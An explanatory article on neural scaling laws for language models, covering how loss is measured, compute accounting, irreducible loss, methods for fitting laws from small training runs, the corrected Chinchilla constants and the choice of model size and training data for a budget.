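# Neural scaling laws and the economics of building and deploying AI systems

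## What scaling laws say and where the costs of AI arise

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's performance to its size, the quantity of data it learned from and the amount of arithmetic its training took. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, follow such laws over a very wide range of sizes. Their prediction error falls smoothly as these resources grow, but each further gain takes a larger increase than the last. Developers care about these laws because a large model is so expensive that they can usually train it only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out. A law fitted on small, cheap models lets them forecast a large model's performance before they commit the money.

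### Loss, explained through one word

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, such as a word. Suppose the text is "She poured the milk into her", and the model assigns 50% to "cup", 25% to "coffee" and 25% to "tea". The loss on this word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the word that came next. If that word was "cup", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it was "coffee", the loss is 1.39. The loss would be 4.61 if the model had assigned the right word only 1%, and zero if it had assigned it 100%.

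The model's loss is the average of these numbers over a large body of text outside the training data. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model with a loss of 1.9 nats is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options, since e^1.9 is roughly 6.7.

A language model can be perfectly calibrated and still have a high loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) defines a calibrated model as one whose probabilities match observed frequencies, so that words given a 70% probability come next 70% of the time. A model that ignored the context and always gave each word its overall frequency in the language would meet this definition, but it would have a high loss and be nearly useless. To lower its loss, a model has to use the information in the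 preceding text to predict the next word.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count, N, is the model's size. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes and generates. D is the number of tokens used in training, counting repeats, although the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated text may help less than new text. Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations, not the number per second.

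Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so reading or writing one token takes about 2N operations. Inference, the running of a finished model, uses only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the loss. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, or another 4N operations, which brings the total to 6N per training token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this count, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of scaling analysis, still does.

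Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues' model, has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). Training it took about 6ND, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations, and each token it processes afterwards takes 2N, or 140 billion. Using the model has therefore taken as many operations as training it once users have put 3D, or 4.2 trillion, tokens through it.

The 2N rule has two common exceptions. First, many recent models contain separate "experts" and activate only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so N should be 37 billion. Second, long inputs raise the computation per token above 2N. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller formula with a term for attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. In a standard model with an internal width of 8,000, this term adds about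 1% to the computation per token at a context of 1,000 tokens and doubles it at 96,000.

### What a power law means in numbers

For compute, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant and 0.05 is the exponent, the power that sets how much loss falls for each multiplication of the input. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what is left. From a loss of 3.00, successive tenfold steps lead to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. The gains shrink from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26 while the compute bill goes from 10 times the original to 100 times to 1,000 times.

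Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰). Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports the same figure from the original graph, where loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. The graph looks encouraging because both axes are logarithmic, which turns any power law into a straight line, and because the horizontal axis spans a much wider range than the vertical one. If accuracy is defined as 1/loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy.

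### The irreducible loss

That figure needs careful reading because some of the loss can never be removed. Suppose that people who begin the sentence about the milk go on with "coffee" half the time, "tea" 30% of the time and "cup" 20%. No model can determine which of them is writing, so the best possible model gives exactly those probabilities, and its average loss is 1.03 nats. The model described earlier, with its 50% on "cup", averages 1.25. The difference of 0.22 is reducible loss, which better training could remove. The 1.03 is the irreducible loss, or the entropy of the text.

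Hoffmann and colleagues put this floor into their formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Their fit put E at about 1.69 nats per token. An online post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, rewrites the fit as a function of compute alone. At 10²⁴ operations it gives a loss of 1.91, only 0.22 above E. The table starts both kinds of law from that point. The laws come from different texts and experiments, so the comparison is only an illustration.

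| Compute, relative to 10²⁴ operations | Loss with exponent 0.05 and no floor | Loss with a floor of 1.69 | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.36 | 1.77 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 1.72 | 0.03 |

If the loss has a floor of 1.69, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.91. The million-to-one figure describes small models whose losses were still high, and it does not hold for large ones. Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by only 3.5%, but it removes 30% of the loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives an exponent of 1/6 for this part of the loss from theory, which gives 64 times. Liu adds that early fits got biased exponents because they assumed a floor of zero.

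Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend lines had to level off, since the entropy of language sets a minimum loss, though they saw no sign of this in their data. To show why the distance from that minimum matters, they suggested imagining a string of random characters added to every text. Every model's loss would rise by the same amount without the models getting worse, but any percentage improvement in total loss would look smaller. A small drop in loss near the minimum could therefore be a large gain in quality.

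The height of the floor is unsettled because nobody can observe it directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues work with a range from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) argues that the floor could approach zero for models that read very long contexts, because in any finite collection of text, a long enough passage occurs only once and so has only one continuation. This is true of the collection, but the argument is weaker for text that nobody has written yet, where the same passage could still continue in several ways.

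*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the floor on a model's error at a particular task into a part that extra context can remove and a "subjective" part that it cannot. A customer's order number is an example of the first part, because a model drafting a letter cannot guess the number but can copy it from a file. If a firm needs less error than the subjective part leaves, neither a larger model nor more context will be enough, and the paper advises against automating that part of the task.

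### Where the idea came from

Researchers had long drawn learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill drew them for a language task with up to a billion words. Theory mostly predicted that learning curves would have exponents of 0.5 or 1, which would have made error fall quickly as data grew. At an exponent of 0.5, four times the data halves the error.

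Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu then measured the curves on a large scale in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, they cut training sets into portions that roughly doubled in size and searched for the best model at each step, using about 50 years of processor time in all. Power laws appeared in all four areas, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times the data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times at 0.07, which is typical of language. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. For example, two quite different kinds of word-level language model had almost the same exponent, 0.066. The power law does not hold with very little data, when a model can only guess, and it should stop holding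 when the model has enough data to reach irreducible error, though none of the team's real applications got that far.

These curves plotted error against the quantity of data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) set out to predict error from both the model and the quantity of data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, added compute and concentrated on the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Performance depended on scale, and hardly at all on the shape of a network of a given size. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in the same year with 175 billion parameters. In 2022, after training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

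These scaling laws came from measurement, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of them, which made it hard to tell when to trust them. Researchers have since proposed explanations. Liu attributes the effect of model size to the network's width and depth, and the effect of data to the way training slows down. Liu predicts an exponent of 1/3 for both, compared with fitted values of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data.

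### Fixed and marginal costs

Fixed costs are what a developer pays once to have a system. They include pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text, and any later training. They also include experiments before the main run, even failed ones, as well as data collection and cleaning, and staff salaries. The 6ND rule covers only the arithmetic of pretraining. Marginal costs are what someone pays for each further use: inference, at about 2N operations per token, and checking the output.

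An example with invented prices shows how differently these costs behave. Let 10¹⁸ operations cost one dollar. Training a model like Chinchilla then costs about $590,000, and suppose that experiments, data and staff bring the fixed cost to $3 million. A million tokens of use cost 14 cents. If customers use a trillion tokens in all, each million must also carry $3 of fixed cost. If they use 100 trillion, its share is 3 cents. The 14 cents stay the same. (In practice an operation tends to cost more in writing than in training, because a model that produces one token at a time keeps its chips waiting for memory.)

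At these prices, a 500-token answer costs less than a hundredth of a cent to produce. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends one minute on it, the review costs a dollar, about 14,000 times as much. Cheaper inference therefore does little to reduce the total cost when people must read every answer.

Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but it is a quarter of the size and so needs only a quarter of the arithmetic for each token. Because smaller models are cheaper to run, some developers spend more on training a small model, continuing for far longer than would be best for the training budget alone, to reduce the cost of each use.

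Diminishing returns make improvements in model quality increasingly expensive. If reducible loss falls with the 1/6 power of compute, the compute required grows as the sixth power of the improvement, so cutting reducible loss by 10% takes 1.88 times as much compute. A developer who has spent $10 million on compute must spend $18.8 million for a model with 10% lower reducible loss, $35.4 million for the next 10% cut and $66.6 million for the one after. The extra spending nearly doubles at each step, while the reduction in loss gets slightly smaller. Better models also cost more to run. Under the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, the best model size grows with about the square root of compute, so the $66.6 million model would cost around 2.6 times as much per token as the original.

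Scaling may still be a good investment. Loss is a technical measure, and Forethought notes that financial returns could rise much faster than loss falls. If they do, a developer can profit even when large increases in compute reduce loss only slightly, and has reason to spend as much as it can raise.

Each decision depends on the one before it. A developer fits a scaling law to small training runs, uses it to choose the model's size and the amount of training data, and tries to predict what a model with the forecast loss will be able to do. It then decides how much to spend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks, and on letting the model reason for longer at each use. Before committing, it has to estimate how soon better methods and cheaper chips will make the same ability possible on a smaller budget. A firm that might use the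 system decides whether a task is worth automating and how far, and then whether to build its own system or share one that somebody else has paid for. The last question is how much a frontier system costs and who can pay for it.

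## Fitting a scaling law from small training runs

To plan a large training run, a developer first trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fits a curve to their losses and extends the curve to the large run's budget. The small runs together may cost less than a thousandth of the large one, but the effect of any error in the exponent grows as the curve is extended further. In the two best-known scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated that the best model size grows as about C^0.73, where C is training compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated about C^0.5. At the compute budget of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, the Kaplan law gives a best size of about 800 billion.

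### The procedure, step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, carried out the whole procedure on academic supercomputers. They began with a grid of 16 transformers and twelve compute budgets. The models ranged from 5 million to 901 million parameters, each about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and the budgets doubled from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. Since training takes 6ND operations, the budget and the model size together fix the number of tokens. At the largest budget, a model with 100 million parameters can be trained on 43 billion tokens, and one with 901 million on 4.7 billion.

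Each model then needs suitable values for important settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the number of tokens the model processes between updates. Searching at every size would have taken too much compute, so the team searched on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the best settings and checked those laws at 220 million. The search took 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations, more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ used in the runs for fitting the scaling law itself.

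After training, the team measured each model's loss on 160 million tokens of unseen text, found the best model size at each of the twelve compute budgets and fitted a power law to the twelve points. To see how much chance could change the result, they added random noise to the losses and refitted many times. On general web text, the exponent stayed between 0.49 and 0.50. They extended the line to Chinchilla's budget, 23,000 times their largest, and got a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The settings search and the fit together used about 0.06% of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

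The last step is to check the fit against a larger run. The team trained a 901-million-parameter model with 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. This budget was only about three times the largest in the grid, so the check gives little evidence for an extrapolation of 23,000 times. OpenAI extrapolated much further than threefold for GPT-4. It reported in 2023 that it had fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and that the curve had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, though predicting what a model with that loss can do is a separate problem.

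Some versions of the procedure need less compute. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that including losses recorded partway through training greatly improves a fit, even though a half-finished run differs from one planned to be short. A developer can sometimes also reuse the shape of a law fitted to another family of transformers and train just one model of its own.

### Three ways to fit the runs

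Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways.

The training-curve method keeps the model sizes fixed and varies the length of training. The team trained each size, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times, for a different length each time, and plotted loss against compute throughout each run. They then found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a power law to those models.

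The equal-compute method, often called IsoFLOP, compares models of different sizes trained with the same amount of compute. For each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, the team trained models of many sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. Loss plotted against size forms a valley. At 10²¹ operations, for example, a model with 0.7 billion parameters can be trained on 238 billion tokens, and one with 11.2 billion parameters on 15 billion. A later fit to the same runs predicts that both would finish with a loss of about 2.37, because the smaller model has too few parameters and the larger one too little data. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens would reach 2.31. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law to the nine lowest points.

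The loss curve is shallow around its minimum, which makes the best model size hard to find. At this budget, a size that is wrong by a factor of two raises the loss by only 0.015 nats. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that the random starting values of the parameters can change a model's loss by up to 4%, or 0.09 nats here, which is more than the increase from missing the best size by a factor of four.

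The parabola is also only an approximation. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tests the method on simulated data without noise. The method finds the true optimum when the exponents for size and data are equal, but the parabola's lowest point shifts sideways when they differ. This leaves the fitted exponent accurate but makes the line too high or too low, so the recommended size is wrong.

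The parametric method fits one formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses of all the runs. The fitting program adjusts the five constants until the predicted losses are close to the measured ones, using a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. Calculus then gives the formula's best model size for any compute budget.

| Method | Exponent for model size | Published 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
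| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Equal compute | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Parametric formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

### The error in the parametric fit

The parametric result was wrong, although it looks the most precise. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate it in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind never released the raw results of its equal-compute runs, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so the team downloaded the figure in DeepMind's paper as a vector file. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's color, to within about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs, of which they excluded five that had very little data for their size and unusually high losses.

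| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

Two mistakes produced the difference. First, the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up. The average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so the remaining improvements looked negligible and the program stopped before it reached the best constants. It also stopped early each time the team refitted the formula to random samples of the runs, so the constants hardly changed and the interval came out far too narrow. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Second, the paper printed β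 as 0.28, although the value in its source files was 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, this rounding raises the data term by about 13%.

Neither mistake changes the predicted loss much, but both greatly change the recommended model. The table shows the best use of Gopher's budget, 5.76 × 10²³ operations, under each set of constants.

| Constants | Predicted loss of Chinchilla | Best size | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
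|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.94 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.92 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Corrected | 1.97 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The three predicted losses are within 3% of one another, but the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters varies fivefold. The first two rows differ only because two exponents and the floor were rounded. A formula can therefore be accurate enough to forecast loss but not to choose a model's size.

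The corrected constants agree with the other two methods and with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. They still leave the best ratio for larger models quite uncertain. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues find that the data are consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which correspond to models of 2 trillion down to 650 billion parameters.

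B is also much less certain than the exponent for model size. When the replicators put the five outlier runs back, B rose to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, while the exponent stayed at 0.51. A higher B with a higher β gives almost the same curve over the range of the data, so the runs cannot determine B and β separately. The constants only make sense as a set, so it is a mistake to combine B from one fit with β from another.

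### The test on Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with one large run, Chinchilla. DeepMind had trained its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on 300 billion tokens. The team estimated that the best size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and they gave Chinchilla 70 billion.

In the corrected formula, Gopher's limited data adds 0.13 to the loss and its limited size adds only 0.05, giving a predicted loss of 2.00. For Chinchilla the two terms are nearly equal, at 0.08 each, and the predicted loss is 1.97.

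This small difference in loss came with a large difference in test results. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also predicted text better in every part of a large public collection, but the team put less weight on that result because Chinchilla's training data was four times as large as Gopher's and so more likely to include some of the test passages.

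The comparison is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but much weaker evidence for any exact ratio. The two models also differed in their optimizer (the program that updates the parameters), how they split text into tokens, and their mix of training text. Nobody trained a model with 40 billion or 100 billion parameters on the same budget to see whether it would do better still. At a smaller scale, 10²¹ operations, the team directly compared a model of the size they recommended with one of the size the 2020 law recommended, and theirs did clearly better.

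### Why the 2020 law gave a different answer

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for 250,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Under the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The difference between the two laws widens with each further tenfold increase in compute. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the 2020 law by Kaplan and colleagues gives only about 120 billion tokens, or one for every seven parameters.

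Part of the explanation is how the 2020 team counted parameters. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary with numbers stored in a table called the embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of N because the losses of models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single line. The table holds a tiny share of a large model's parameters but can hold most of a small model's.

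Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, calculated the effect of leaving out embedding parameters. From the sizes of the Chinchilla models, they estimated that a model with N non-embedding parameters has about 47,500 × N^(1/3) embedding parameters. A model with a million parameters by the 2020 count therefore has 5.7 million in total, and one with a billion has 1.05 billion. Growth that looks a thousandfold under the 2020 count is about 180-fold in total parameters, which makes the best model size appear to rise much faster with compute than it does.

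They then used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models spanning the range of sizes in the 2020 study, and counted parameters as that study had. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the formula's corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. For five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 when all parameters were counted and 0.74 when embedding parameters were left out.

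In their experiments, Porian and colleagues first reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its suspected causes one at a time. Their starting exponent was higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 directly and got 0.73 only after adjusting for batch size.

| Set-up, with each change added to those above it | Exponent, general web text | Exponent, Reddit-linked text | Best tokens per parameter, general web text |
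|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It is as large as the embedding, and leaving out its arithmetic understates the compute by about 10% in the largest of these models and 90% in the smallest.

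Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. In the 2020 set-up it lasted for 1.57 billion tokens at every model size. A small model on a small budget should have finished training before that, but it had to read extra text to complete the warm-up. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data appeared to grow more slowly with scale than it does. When Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, the exponent dropped by 0.1.

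Tuning the batch size and learning rate closed the remaining gap. With half a million tokens per batch, the small models made only a few hundred updates at their optimal training length, which is probably too few. Smaller batches and a matching learning rate let them learn more from the same text.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead suspected the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the 2020 team had set this decay for runs of about 130 billion tokens. A loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a similar explanation, tracing the error to extrapolation from early, unconverged training. The experiments suggest that this was not the main cause. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and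 the set-up that recovered 0.50 had no decay and also used losses from partway through training. In Pearce and Song's experiments, planned decay over several lengths of training raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. Decay lowers a model's final loss but has little effect on the best model size.

Both explanations involve the output layer and the embedding, but they differ in how much they attribute to them. Pearce and Song explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73 almost entirely by how these layers are counted. Porian and colleagues start from the measured exponent of 0.88, and explaining it also requires the warm-up and the batch size. Their evidence is stronger because they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song and changed one factor at a time, although their largest model was still far smaller than the largest in the Chinchilla study.

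### The claim that a "bug" misled the industry

In July 2026 an article that spread on Chinese social media said that a bug in the 2020 paper had misled the whole industry for two years and wasted a trillion dollars of compute. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a commentary on the article's sources, traces the word "bug" to Diogo Almeida, who worked on language models at OpenAI at the time. Almeida says he missed the problem too, and asks for a corrective note on the paper. The article's claim that French models learn grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones came from a reader's comment under Almeida's blog post.

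The 2020 exponent was badly off, and developers acted on it. Porian and colleagues write that the exponent influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and Gopher on about one. MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

"Bug" is a poor description, however, because it suggests a hidden slip in the code. Kaplan and colleagues said openly that they left out the embedding and why, and they reported the length of their warm-up. They also noticed the batch-size problem and tried to correct for it. But a team in 2020 could have counted the output layer and shortened the warm-up, so the commentary overstates its case when it says that any team working under the conditions of that year would have got the same biased curve.

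By the corrected formula, a model with the best proportions could have matched Gopher's loss with roughly half of Gopher's compute, and GPT-3's loss with roughly 60% of GPT-3's compute. The GPT-3 figure is less certain because GPT-3 was trained on different text. The error therefore wasted a large share of the budgets of a few models trained between 2020 and 2022, which is far less than a trillion dollars.

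### Why loss might follow a power law

The fitting procedure doesn't explain why the curves have this shape. One possible explanation is that a model learns the common patterns in its data before the rare ones. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) gives an informal version of this account, which Eric Michaud and colleagues had earlier made precise. If the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to 1/k^1.3, then once a model has learned the n most common patterns, the share of text that depends on the others falls roughly as 1/n^0.3. Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns learned then roughly halves the remaining loss.

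Liu, drawing on three papers, first explains how loss depends on a network's width and depth. A language model has to represent many more features of text than it has internal dimensions, so the features share dimensions and interfere with one another, which adds a loss proportional to 1/width. The layers reduce error mainly by averaging, as repeated measurements do, which leaves a loss proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as depth times width squared. If depth and width grow in step, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss that falls as 1/width falls as 1/N^(1/3).

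The corrected constants are a better test of this theory than the original ones. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.333 for both size and data. The measured exponent for size is 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02, which fits the prediction. The exponent for data was originally well below the prediction and is now 0.366, less than two standard errors above it. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not settle which theory is right, because a theory based on the frequency of patterns can produce the same exponents with a suitable choice of frequencies.

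Developers still have to measure the floor E and the coefficients A and B in experiments, because theory does not yet predict them. Kaplan and colleagues point out that such constants depend on the vocabulary and on how a model splits text into tokens, and have no fundamental meaning. Theory also gives little guidance on when the exponents will change with the data. The Chinese company DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 for model size on the same text linked from Reddit where Porian and colleagues found 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its higher value to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on the same text more than once.

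### Signs of a bad fit

A poor fit often looks good on a graph. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to a restricted part of a public collection of runs, where it explained 95% of the variation in loss. Its error far outside the fitted range was still about four times its error inside. On a second collection the fit explained the same share, and the error grew nearly sevenfold. More useful warning signs are these:

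- Different methods give different answers for the same runs. The parametric fit put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, while the training curves put it at 67 billion.
- The interval is too narrow for the number of runs. Uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of that number, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the published interval of 0.454 to 0.455 would have required about 600,000 runs.
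- The errors have a pattern. If the formula is too high for small models and too low for large ones, it has the wrong shape, and the mistake will grow with extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best size bend below their straight line at high budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.
- The exponent changes with the way of counting parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the parameter counts of the Chinchilla models on purpose and found that the main results survive sizable errors. They are most sensitive to errors that add to every count or change steadily with size, and a missing embedding is an error of this kind.
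- The best small models finish training during the warm-up, or after only a few hundred updates. Their losses then partly reflect poor settings.
- The curve misses the next larger run. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor predicted the losses at higher budgets well when they had tuned the settings for each size, and poorly in their other experiments. They suggest using a predictable trend as evidence of good tuning.
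- Nobody else can repeat the fit. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed about 50 studies of scaling laws and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce them. A usable report gives the loss of every run, the rule for counting parameters and compute, the training settings, the starting values of the fitting program and the unrounded constants.

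## Choosing model size and training data for a given budget

The same amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. A fitted scaling law lets a developer calculate which combination gives the lowest loss, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. Most developers now use far more text than that, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At the largest budgets, developers are limited by the supply of text.

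### Deriving the best split

The calculation minimizes the parametric formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, for a fixed budget of C = 6ND operations. A larger model has a smaller size term, A/N^α, but it leaves compute for fewer tokens, which raises the data term, B/D^β. The loss is lowest where a small change in size moves the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the derivative to zero puts that point at

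α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving gives the closed form in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The size term falls as N^−α, and N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the size term falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term falls at the same rate. If the developer always uses the best split, the reducible loss therefore follows a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α+β).

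The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' replication are A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, G is 0.120, and the exponents on C/6 are 0.513 for model size and 0.487 for data. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the best model has 96 billion parameters and should train on 1.7 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. Its predicted loss is 1.96, the sum of a size term of 0.073, a data term of 0.069 and the floor of 1.817.

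The next table shows what happens if the developer splits the same budget differently between model size and training data. The last column gives the share of the budget that would have been enough to reach the same loss with the best split.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Reducible loss | Share of budget needed at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | 7.0 trillion | 290 | 0.160 | 52% |
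| 48 billion | 3.5 trillion | 73 | 0.147 | 84% |
| 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 0.143 | 100% |
| 192 billion | 0.87 trillion | 4.5 | 0.147 | 84% |
| 383 billion | 0.43 trillion | 1.1 | 0.160 | 51% |

Training a model of half or twice the best size wastes about a sixth of the compute, and training one whose size is off by a factor of four wastes about half. A developer with another reason to prefer a smaller model can therefore train one with only a modest waste of compute.

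With these constants, the exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.178. Increasing compute tenfold therefore cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and halving that loss takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times the compute. To halve it, the developer in the example would need a 700-billion-parameter model, 11.6 trillion training tokens and 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The total loss would fall only from 1.96 to 1.89.

The figure of 49 depends heavily on where the fit puts the floor. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) fitted a related formula to small models trained on other text, and got a much lower floor of 0.5, with exponents of 0.112 and 0.126. Under their fit, halving the loss above the floor would take over 100,000 times the compute. The best split between model size and data hardly changes, however, with the best model size growing as C^0.53 under their exponents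 and C^0.51 here.

### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

If α and β are equal, model size and training data should both grow as the square root of compute, and the ratio of data to size stays constant at (B/A)^(1/α). The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter is based on this constant ratio. Setting D = 20N turns C = 6ND into C = 120N², so the best size is the square root of C/120. For 10²⁴ operations, the rule gives 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, which is close to the result of the full calculation.

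In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) separately estimated the constants on a different collection of web text, C4, and their formula also gives a ratio of just under 20. With the corrected constants above, the ratio falls only from 18 at 10²⁴ operations to 16 at 10²⁶, well within the fit's range of 4 to 40.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is less reliable when the training text changes. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of a text collection, each cleaned differently. Filtering the text, or having a language model rewrite it, changed the fitted exponents, and the best number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude. A developer with a new data mixture should therefore repeat the small training runs instead of relying on the rule.

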